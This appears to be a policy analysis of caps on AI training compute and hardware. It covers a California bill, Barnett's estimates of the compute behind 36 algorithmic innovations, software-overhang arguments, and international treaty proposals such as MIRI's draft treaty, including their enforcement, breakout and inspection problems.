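Becker argues that developers are building more powerful systems much faster than they are building safeguards. His supporters mainly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks this could fully begin in 2027, which would leave very little time to pass a law.

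Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill for the same reason. He would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier because he would have worried too much that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He still sees that risk but now thinks it has to be taken. He expects critics to say the bill favors the largest companies, a common objection to AI regulation, and replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies it would restrict. This seems right, since smaller developers would have no cap.

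Some employees of those companies welcomed the bill, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, liked other parts of it but worried about limiting compute by percentage.

Lifland and colleagues say that, "quite optimistically", the bill might provide an extra year or so. Politicians could use the time to negotiate national and international limits, and researchers could use it to work on safety. The verified reports would also help with almost any later policy, even if the cap proved too loose.

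### Where the bill could fail

The objection Lifland and colleagues emphasise most is that both the cap and the lag cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could do its research with smaller models. Developers could do a lot of research below that threshold, since training DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they could do more as algorithms improve.

The exemption could quickly weaken the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if the lag is several months, a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably already outperform the older, larger models that the developer would be allowed to use. The developer could then automate its research with the small model, and the lag would hardly slow it down. The $1 billion test has a similar gap, because it counts only research on models above the threshold. A company that moved enough of its research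 to smaller models might escape the cap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, which looks like the most important change legislators could make.

Verification is also weak. Independent checks would begin 18 months after the cap does, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. A developer whose compute grew 3.3-fold a year would have about six times as much by then. Until October 2028, the cap would depend largely on companies' own reports, and companies could choose whichever method of counting operations made their research share look smallest. Whistleblowers might expose a company that lied, but probably not one that classified its computing in its own favor.

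Even without these gaps, the cap may arrive too late. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks there is about an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start. The other forecasters who analysed the bill expect this later in 2027. Many people would dispute these very short timelines, but a 1 April start would also be extremely fast for a bill that legislators have only just received.

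The legislature has not yet considered the bill. Its session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could also override the bill. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft federal bill that nobody has formally introduced, would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

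## What caps would do to the discovery of better algorithms

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap, because they let people do more with the same compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that limits on compute would probably no longer be workable if one gaming card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap might slow the progress that undermines it. Barnett set out to measure how much compute that search has taken.

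### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used. Both companies had built on their own earlier models, so he also went through the papers on those. The oldest innovation, from 2014, is a way of scheduling work inside a chip, and DeepSeek published the newest in December 2024. The list covers model designs, data filtering, lower-precision arithmetic and ways of dividing a model among many chips. Some of these let the chips perform operations faster but don't reduce how many are needed.

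For each innovation, he estimated the total operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and the combined peak speed of the chips. The 2017 transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the extra models trained to see which parts of the design mattered. The training used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Their combined speed was about 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

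Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns. They can run a few steps and measure the speed, although this may take a huge number of chips. PTD-P, which combines three ways of splitting up the work of training, is the extreme case. Its developers tested it on hardware with a combined speed of 479,232 TFLOP/s, equal to 1,536 A100s.

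Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The amount of hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (interval 1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the increase. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible operations will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. A fixed cap would therefore block a growing share of new research, even as older discoveries made the cap less restrictive.

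### What each cap would have blocked

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a cap. A strict FLOP cap, equal to the training compute of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, would have blocked only about half of them, as would a strict hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which probably have enough chips already.

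The estimates for each innovation in his appendix can be used to check whether the two caps block the same half. The counts below are calculated from those estimates and are not his own. They assume that training GPT-2 took 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a common estimate, and that eight H100s run at 7,912 TFLOP/s.

| Result | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Within both caps | 11 | The transformer; AdamW, a standard method for updating parameters; FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention |
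| Over the hardware cap only | 7 | PTD-P; ZeRO, which spreads the data needed for training across chips to save memory |
| Over the FLOP cap only | 2 | Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs; removing duplicate lines from web text |
| Over both caps | 3 | GPipe and tensor parallelism, two ways of splitting a model among chips; FP8-LM, a method for 8-bit training |
| Over the FLOP cap, hardware unknown | 12 | The Chinchilla scaling laws, which balance model size against data; DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design |
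| Within the FLOP cap, hardware unknown | 1 | SentencePiece, which divides text into tokens |

The FLOP cap would have blocked 17 of the 36 innovations, and the hardware cap would have blocked 10 of the 23 that have a hardware estimate. Only three are known to exceed both caps, so the two together would have blocked at least 24 of the 36, or two-thirds.

These results don't depend much on the exact limits. Barnett's example of a hardware cap, 5,000 TFLOP/s, would have blocked the same ten innovations as a cap of eight H100s. Doubling the limit to 16 H100s would have allowed only two more, though another two would have exceeded it by only 1% to 2%. GPT-2's compute is uncertain because OpenAI never published it. If the true figure was 2 × 10^21 FLOP, grouped-query attention and GPipe would also have fitted under the FLOP cap, but the two caps together would still have blocked 23 innovations.

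The seven innovations that exceed only the hardware cap are mostly methods for training across many chips. A researcher with a large cluster could have tested them in short runs under a FLOP cap, but under a hardware cap, running an experiment for longer would not show whether a method works on 1,000 chips. A laboratory with eight chips has little use for such a method, so if the hardware cap applied to everyone, losing this research would mainly make it harder to build very large models later, or in any project that the government exempted.

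A FLOP cap blocks more of the research that helps people get better results from a given amount of compute than a hardware cap does. Researchers had to train many models of different sizes to work out the Chinchilla scaling laws, which took about 10^23 FLOP. The result is useful to anyone choosing how large a model to train, even on a small budget. A FLOP cap therefore seems better suited to slowing the kind of progress that makes a cap less effective.

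Whether a cap would have blocked an innovation depends even more on the innovation's date than on the type of cap. Seven of the ten innovations from before 2020 would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, but none of the eight from 2024 would have. Of those eight, the one that needed the least compute used almost twice the limit, and several used about a hundred times as much. "About half" is an average over a decade in which research came to use far more compute, so the same cap would probably block much more than half of the research done today.

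Some caution is needed here because five of the eight came from DeepSeek itself and, as Barnett notes, developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek was also building a large model, so it had good reason to test ideas at large scale even if it could have discovered them at a smaller one.

### Which way the gaps push the result

Barnett counted only the compute used in the experiments reported for each successful idea, and most failed attempts and early trials are never published. This makes caps look weaker than they would be, but the effect on his count is modest. If every innovation with a FLOP estimate had taken ten times as many operations, the GPT-2 cap would have blocked 21 of the 36 instead of 17.

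He also left out most of the later work that checks whether an idea holds up in larger models. DeepSeek, for example, spent 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP testing "fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, although OpenAI had already spent 6.6 × 10^22 on it. The estimates don't include the earlier research each idea built on, either. They treat the compute for PTD-P as negligible, so it easily passes the FLOP cap, but PTD-P extends tensor parallelism, which took 7 × 10^22 FLOP and would have been far over the limit. Both omissions again make caps look weaker than they would be.

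Missing hardware figures have the same effect. Of the 13 innovations without a hardware figure, 12 exceed the FLOP cap, and six of those used more than 10^23 operations. Eight H100s running at 40% utilisation would take about a year to perform 10^23 operations, so the researchers behind those six probably had more hardware. If all 12 exceeded the hardware cap, that cap would have blocked 22 of the 36 innovations, or 61%.

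The effect of including closed models is harder to estimate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work at the largest scales, and their unpublished innovations may have taken more compute to develop than those in open models. They may also have secret innovations that took little compute. The compute-heavy innovations seem more likely to dominate, but there are no data to confirm this.

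The study makes caps look stronger than they would be, because it takes the compute used in the past as given, while researchers under a cap would change how they work. They could use smaller models, stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test. This could matter more than the missing failures, which bias the result in the other direction. If researchers could have made every discovery with a tenth of the operations, the GPT-2 cap would have blocked only 11 innovations.

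Waiting would help about as much, because a real FLOP cap would renew, while Barnett's test treats it as a single allowance. A team with 10^21 FLOP a month could have run the experiments for 25 of the 36 innovations within a year each. The other 11 would each have taken between five and a half and 32 years.

Of the gaps in Barnett's study, post-training has changed the most since he did it. In mid-2025 post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training, so he thought its innovations might also take less compute to develop, and that leaving them out would make caps look more effective than they are. That may no longer be true. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a DeepSeek reasoning model, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3. That is roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than for any innovation on Barnett's list. Smaller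 experiments can still produce useful methods, though. R1-Zero's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, a gain large enough that researchers might have noticed it in a test that used much less compute.

Finally, a count gives every innovation equal weight, so the transformer matters no more than SentencePiece. Blocking half of the innovations could therefore have prevented nearly all of the progress or hardly any, depending on which half. Barnett suggests that future studies compare the resources used to develop each innovation with the compute it saved.

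### Does progress need large-scale experiments?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides part of that comparison. An earlier study had estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested important innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and adding estimates from other studies still left the total below a hundredfold. For models as large as the notable ones of 2023, they extrapolated a gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer supplied 352-fold of this, the Chinchilla balance 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. (These gains multiply together.)

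The paper also argues that limits on compute make it harder to discover improvements that depend on scale, because an idea that would be transformative in large models may look modest in a small experiment. Some ideas might even make small models worse, and nobody under a strict cap would have a reason to pursue them.

Yet the transformer, the most valuable innovation of the period, was among those that took the least compute to discover. Its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 3% of the GPT-2 cap, to show that it was worth using. A very strict cap could therefore leave the next major discovery within reach, while limiting how much anyone could gain from it. But this is only one example, and other breakthroughs might not be visible at small scale, especially since people rarely hear about the ideas that researchers wrongly rejected after small tests.

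*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts more weight on improvements that work at any scale. It argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models, and gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a model close to the leading ones that was built with restricted hardware. This is good evidence against relying on export controls like those DeepSeek faced. It is much weaker evidence about a cap of eight H100s, because pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took some 2,000 times GPT-2's compute. The improvements that work at any scale also seem fairly small, at least among those researchers have tested one at a time.

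How much a cap slows algorithmic progress also depends on whether it freezes compute or cuts it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) considers a company whose training compute stays constant while its algorithms improve. In an example with invented numbers, new algorithms appear to be about three times as efficient as the old ones when used in a run three times as large as last year's, but the gain might be 2.5-fold if both were tested at last year's scale. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, over which compute grows too little to distort the result much, so he expects the dependence on scale to slow progress only slightly.

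That is plausible for a cap set near a developer's current level, but less reassuring for one that forces a company from hundreds of thousands of chips down to eight. Davidson illustrates the effect of a large gap in scale with another invented example, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a stronger link between compute and progress. It looks at the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length and the compute used for training both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derives that the growth rate of task length must be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of task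 length. Under OpenAI's compute projection, agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued.

When both quantities grow steadily, we can't tell which one caused the other. The model also assumes that AI can't improve itself without additional compute. Its experiments are consistent with the theory but limited. A better test may come even if no cap is imposed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute will take an extra year to arrange. If algorithmic progress slows as compute growth does, the case for caps becomes stronger.

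### When AI does the research

Most of the innovations Barnett examined came from people who used chips only to run experiments. AI agents now do part of the research, and they need chips to run too. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute therefore provides both more researchers and more experiments running in parallel.

The formula Tadepalli uses for the speed of software progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a cap cuts compute by a factor of ten, progress slows 2.8-fold when people do all the research and their number stays the same. It slows tenfold when AI agents do all the research and their number falls in proportion to the compute. The actual slowdown should be between these two figures, and should move towards tenfold as agents take over more of the work.

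Tadepalli explains that neither input can fully replace the other, because research needs both ideas to test and chips to test them on. For the same reason, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the claim that AI could improve itself explosively on existing hardware, although it says the shortage would probably matter mainly in the late stages.

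A cap may slow progress less if AI researchers are also better at choosing experiments. An agent that could predict most failed experiments in advance would save the compute they now waste. Nobody knows how much better AI could get at choosing experiments, and the simple formula would not account for this improvement if it changed how much progress each experiment produced.

Barnett's conclusion looks somewhat too pessimistic about caps in 2026, because recent innovations took more compute, some improvements are hard to recognise in small models, and AI researchers need chips of their own. Even so, no cap is likely to stop progress completely, since the transformer and some other innovations took little compute. Barnett thinks caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as laws, and MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the research directly.

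### The software overhang

If the government limits only large training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods. Lifland calls the resulting buildup of unused improvements a "software overhang". When the government later allows larger runs, developers can apply all the improvements at once, and AI may advance suddenly. Meanwhile, China could steal the methods, or they could spread to other developers who face no limit.

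Suppose a government stops a developer from training any new frontier model for two years, while methods become three times as efficient each year. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of the ban would then achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would match a run of 10^28 FLOP. The developer may also have bought more chips during those two years, which would make the jump larger.

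AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that stops scaling up and later resumes would continue at its old speed from where it stopped, or catch up with its old path. If it continues at its old speed, a two-year pause delays everything by two years. If it catches up, the delay starts at two years but is much shorter by the time the most dangerous systems arrive, and this catch-up period could be especially risky because nobody will have had time to study the models in between.

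Delaying training may achieve little by itself. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next model by six weeks but continue its research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the median estimate from his group's model is that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. By comparison, a rule that made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

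These numbers come from a forecasting group that favours limits on research compute, and in its model, software progress is very important. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. Six weeks without a new pre-training run does little to slow progress if researchers spend the time improving the methods that the run will use.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises the same problem with a suggestion from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. They would not make models that predict text better than the limit allows until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unless the agreement also limited algorithmic progress, a company that later broke it could quickly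 get close to where it would have been without the agreement.

They support the proposal anyway. An overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. That faster progress may also never come, because the limit might last or the authorities might lift it gradually. This fairly answers anyone who uses overhang to argue against all delays, but it depends on a government controlling when the delay ends. Theft or a change of political leadership could end it when nobody is ready.

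If researchers need large experiments to discover better methods, a cap on large runs slows discovery too, and fewer unused improvements accumulate. But some methods may already exist that will become useful only with more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms stop improving AI once they get too far ahead of the available training compute. Under a cap, a developer could accumulate such algorithms for years with little visible effect, then benefit from them as soon as its compute increased.

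A cap that covers experiments as well as final training runs reduces the software overhang, but hardware can accumulate instead. Under a FLOP cap, an actor can keep buying chips that it isn't allowed to use fully, so lifting the cap could release both the hardware and any methods discovered in the meantime. Under a share cap, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, a company could move the chips that serve customers back to research.

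A hardware cap leaves the developer with the least idle computing power. After the cap ended, the developer would still have to buy chips, find enough electricity and learn to train across a large cluster. It might also have to develop methods like PTD-P, which the cap would have prevented it from testing. Those steps would slow the burst, unless the developer could rent an existing cluster.

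## Proposals that use both caps, and what each costs

Several proposals for international AI agreements limit both the number of operations used to train a model and the speed of the hardware. The hardware limit makes a forbidden training run very slow for anyone outside the monitored data centres. The limit on operations stops the owners of large monitored data centres from finishing such a run in a few days.

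### The agreement by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would try to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task) until researchers can do so safely. It sets four main limits.

| Limit | What happens above it |
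|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP for a training run | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 FLOP for a training run | Ban |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Ban |
| 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

The treaty would limit further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published many of these models, so nobody can stop people from running them, but the treaty could stop anyone from greatly improving them. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times this limit.

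The memory limit closes a loophole in a pure speed limit. Nvidia's H20 is so slow at arithmetic that 106 of them together are slower than 16 H100s. But each has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 would exceed the memory limit.

The limits on training runs and clusters fit together. In 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform:

16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 1.27 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, 16 chips take about 9 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 2.5 years to reach 10^24. A laboratory with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore pass the first threshold without telling anyone, as Scher and colleagues accept, but would probably give up long before reaching the second.

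Linking many small clusters would be much faster. If 63 laboratories with 16 H100s each could combine their chips over the internet without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The treaty therefore counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training across distant sites. This would be difficult to enforce because, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits, regulators probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

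### Proposals with higher limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would set the limits much higher. In the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP and on running an AI at more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and his colleagues, has the same limit on training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would also ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes the licences that developers and data centres would need at lower levels.

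Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite, mentioning 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as common thresholds for closer scrutiny in regulatory proposals. But Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 FLOP figure as a ban.

| Proposal | Runs that need approval or registration | Banned runs | Hardware that needs approval or monitoring | Banned hardware use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 16 H100s | None |
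| Keep the Future Human | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Running an AI above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | Clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | Above 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Above 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | None given |

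The hardware caps in *A Narrow Path* also make its FLOP caps slow to reach. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. An unlicensed cluster of 10^17 FLOP/s would need just as long to reach 10^25.

Aguirre's two limits are less closely matched. He would require clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor". A cluster just below that speed could reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months, a feasible length for a training run. The thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order were even less closely matched. It required reports on data centres above 10^20 FLOP/s, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, and such a data centre could reach the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. But the order only required reports, so it didn't need to make large runs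 impractical.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to how fast someone runs an AI, not to the chips they own, so it isn't a hardware cap. It addresses a gap in training limits, since a finished model can often do more when given more compute. Unlike the European Commission, he would also count a teacher model's training compute towards its student's total.

Most of these limits apply to a single training run, AI or cluster, not to an actor's total. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a company could therefore own 100 separate laboratories with 16 H100s each, as long as it hadn't split up a larger cluster to avoid monitoring. Together, the laboratories could perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough for 4,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP each, without exceeding any of the treaty's limits. That would allow a lot of research into better algorithms, which is one reason the treaty also restricts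 such research directly. A yearly FLOP cap on each company would limit these experiments without requiring officials to decide which ideas are dangerous, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it in unmonitored laboratories.

### Reasons for the levels

The proposals would ban training runs above thresholds that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 would stop developers from going far beyond the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra, while a ban at 10^24 would rule out even a new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

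The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose the lower figure because nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where a driver who can't tell how far away the edge is should brake immediately.

The low limit also allows for delay, because the institute assumed that the treaty would take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start of that period. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within that range.

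Scher and colleagues chose the other numbers partly for practical reasons. They chose 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower hardware limit would be harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues think a limit of eight might eventually be necessary.

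They also point out that countries have accepted arms limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

One commenter on the institute's post warned that a cap of 10^24 FLOP might be politically unacceptable because it is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and neither of those thresholds bans training. Someone who considers today's models safe could also object that the cluster limit is too strict, because sixteen H100s would take more than 2,300 years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training.

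Another commenter had the opposite worry, that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about three days. The commenter concluded that nobody could enforce such a low limit and that governments should plan so that they don't have to. If 10^20 is enough, neither kind of cap would prevent superintelligence.

### Breaking the rules with existing chips

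In arms control, "breakout" means a sudden attempt to build a forbidden weapon before anyone can stop it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues makes breakout possible because it lets countries keep their chips. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 minutes at 40% utilisation. In 18 days it would match GPT-6 Astra's training compute, although using so many chips efficiently for one run would be difficult.

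A strict hardware cap would leave a company with too few chips for this, but a government could seize the chips its laboratories legally own. If 300,000 laboratories had five H100s each, together they would have as much hardware as Colossus 2.

Governments could instead destroy the chips and dismantle the factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this option because it would also end the harmless uses of AI. They would rather gather the chips at sites that other countries can watch and, if necessary, disable. They would also allow annual limits on chip production. Expiring chip licences, which Keep the Future Human also proposes, could shorten the response time further.

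Eighteen days is very little time for governments to discover a violation, agree on what it means and act. Scher and colleagues' reply is convincing only if inspectors are always present and someone is ready to cut the power immediately. The reply also depends on knowing where the chips are, and *The Closing Window* warns that governments might stockpile hardware before a ban takes effect.

Neither cap would do much about a dangerous model that already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If governments intend to impose limits, this is a good reason to do so before such a model exists.

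### Costs to users and other scientists

Training limits do less harm to AI services than a strict hardware cap would. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a company could keep running its existing models on any number of monitored chips. Under Barnett's example of a hardware cap, it would be limited to five H100s, far too few for a popular service. A FLOP cap could avoid this harm by exempting the computation used for running models for users.

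The treaty could still interrupt services. If inspectors couldn't confirm that a facility was following the rules, its owner would have to switch off the chips. Officials could also restrict the connections between chips, because training generally needs much faster connections than serving does. But slower connections would hamper very large models that run across many chips.

Scientists outside AI would have to deal with inspectors too. Scher and colleagues say that every supercomputer would exceed their cluster limit, even those not used for AI. The limits on training wouldn't apply to weather simulations, but these would have to run in monitored facilities, and they often need the fast connections that inspectors might restrict. One possible solution is to limit the number formats a chip can use. Many simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI does, so a supercomputer could remain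 useful for science while becoming less useful for training.

Some AI models for science would exceed the ban's compute limit. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale. The treaty would allow exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that its director-general considers safe. But either the United States or China could veto an exemption, so a useful medical project might depend on relations between the two governments.

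The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, suggests an approach with fewer drawbacks. Governments would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If developers passed a threshold, governments would encourage them to move compute and staff to serving users, building applications or making the research safer. This would avoid most of the drawbacks until there was evidence of danger. But it requires a reliable way to recognise the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues don't think anyone has one.

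### What inspectors would see

Inspectors enforcing a hardware cap don't need to read a company's code or its customers' messages, but a strict cap would require many more people to register their chips.

Limits on operations affect fewer people but require inspectors to learn more about them. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to disclose all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods from an official list. The treaty's technical body could also request copies of the partly trained model. American and Chinese companies would therefore have to let the other country's officials examine some of their most valuable secrets.

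The treaty has some protections for sensitive information. The company would supervise access to its data and log what officials looked at, and inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices. Military sites could rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues point to the START I nuclear treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

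That precedent is useful but imperfect, because training code reveals much of how to build a model, while flight data show how a missile performs but not how to build it. An inspector could remember a good idea without taking any files. The problem would be smaller if developers could use only methods that everyone already knew, as the official list is meant to ensure, but their data would still be valuable.

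AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes letting inspectors work alongside a company's staff and question them, and compares this to the supervision of banks and nuclear power plants. Such supervision is normal when a government regulates its own companies, but it is much harder to accept when the inspectors work for a rival government.

Governments could also misuse these powers at home. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking researchers and centralising AI hardware could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This is a serious reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but for anyone else the surveillance would be a definite harm with a doubtful benefit.

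### How often the numbers would have to fall

The table shows how far the treaty's limits would have to fall to keep the same abilities out of reach under low, middle and high estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training ban after one year | Training ban after two years | Unmonitored cluster after one year | Unmonitored cluster after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
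| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.3 H100s | 1.8 H100s |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 H100s | 0.16 H100s |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.27 H100s | 0.004 H100s |

Even in the slowest case, the limit on unmonitored clusters would fall below one H100 during the third year. As it fell, more owners would have to move their chips into monitored buildings, though many could still use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

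*A Narrow Path* has an even bigger problem because it aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. If efficiency tripled every year until then, about 3 × 10^17 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 today, and one H100 could perform that in 12 minutes. A commenter on the plan's announcement called this its main weakness, since regulating large data centres doesn't easily stop people from improving algorithms. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, which should slow progress, but human researchers could continue improving algorithms.

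Someone also has to decide when to lower the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel, and tests that show when a model has matched an earlier one with less compute. They point to the EU, which lets the Commission change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. But the Commission has been slow to do so, which shows that a quick procedure doesn't guarantee timely changes.

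The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let its director-general lower a limit immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the change would need approval from both the United States and China, so either could block a stricter limit if it expected the other to benefit. This is a weakness in a system that might need new limits every few months, and it helps explain why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits from having to fall so low that they cover ordinary home computers.

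### The right to compute

A movement in American state politics opposes such limits on principle. In spring 2025, Montana became the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. Montana's law requires any restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

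The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators, has spread the idea. Its *Right to Compute Act* covers hardware, software, algorithms and online services. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, from ALEC's sister organisation ALEC Action, argues that government should have to justify new restrictions and should target illegal conduct instead of the technology itself. Supporters don't oppose every safety rule. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* notes that Montana's law requires risk management for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

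This objection to caps is reasonable, because they restrict people who have done nothing wrong and may never intend to. It applies most strongly to hardware caps. A limit of five H100s would treat a hospital, a film studio and an AI company alike, so a court might not consider it narrowly tailored. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would affect far fewer people and target the activity that worries the government. Preventing a catastrophe would surely be a compelling interest, but the government would have to show that the danger was real and that a milder rule wouldn't work.

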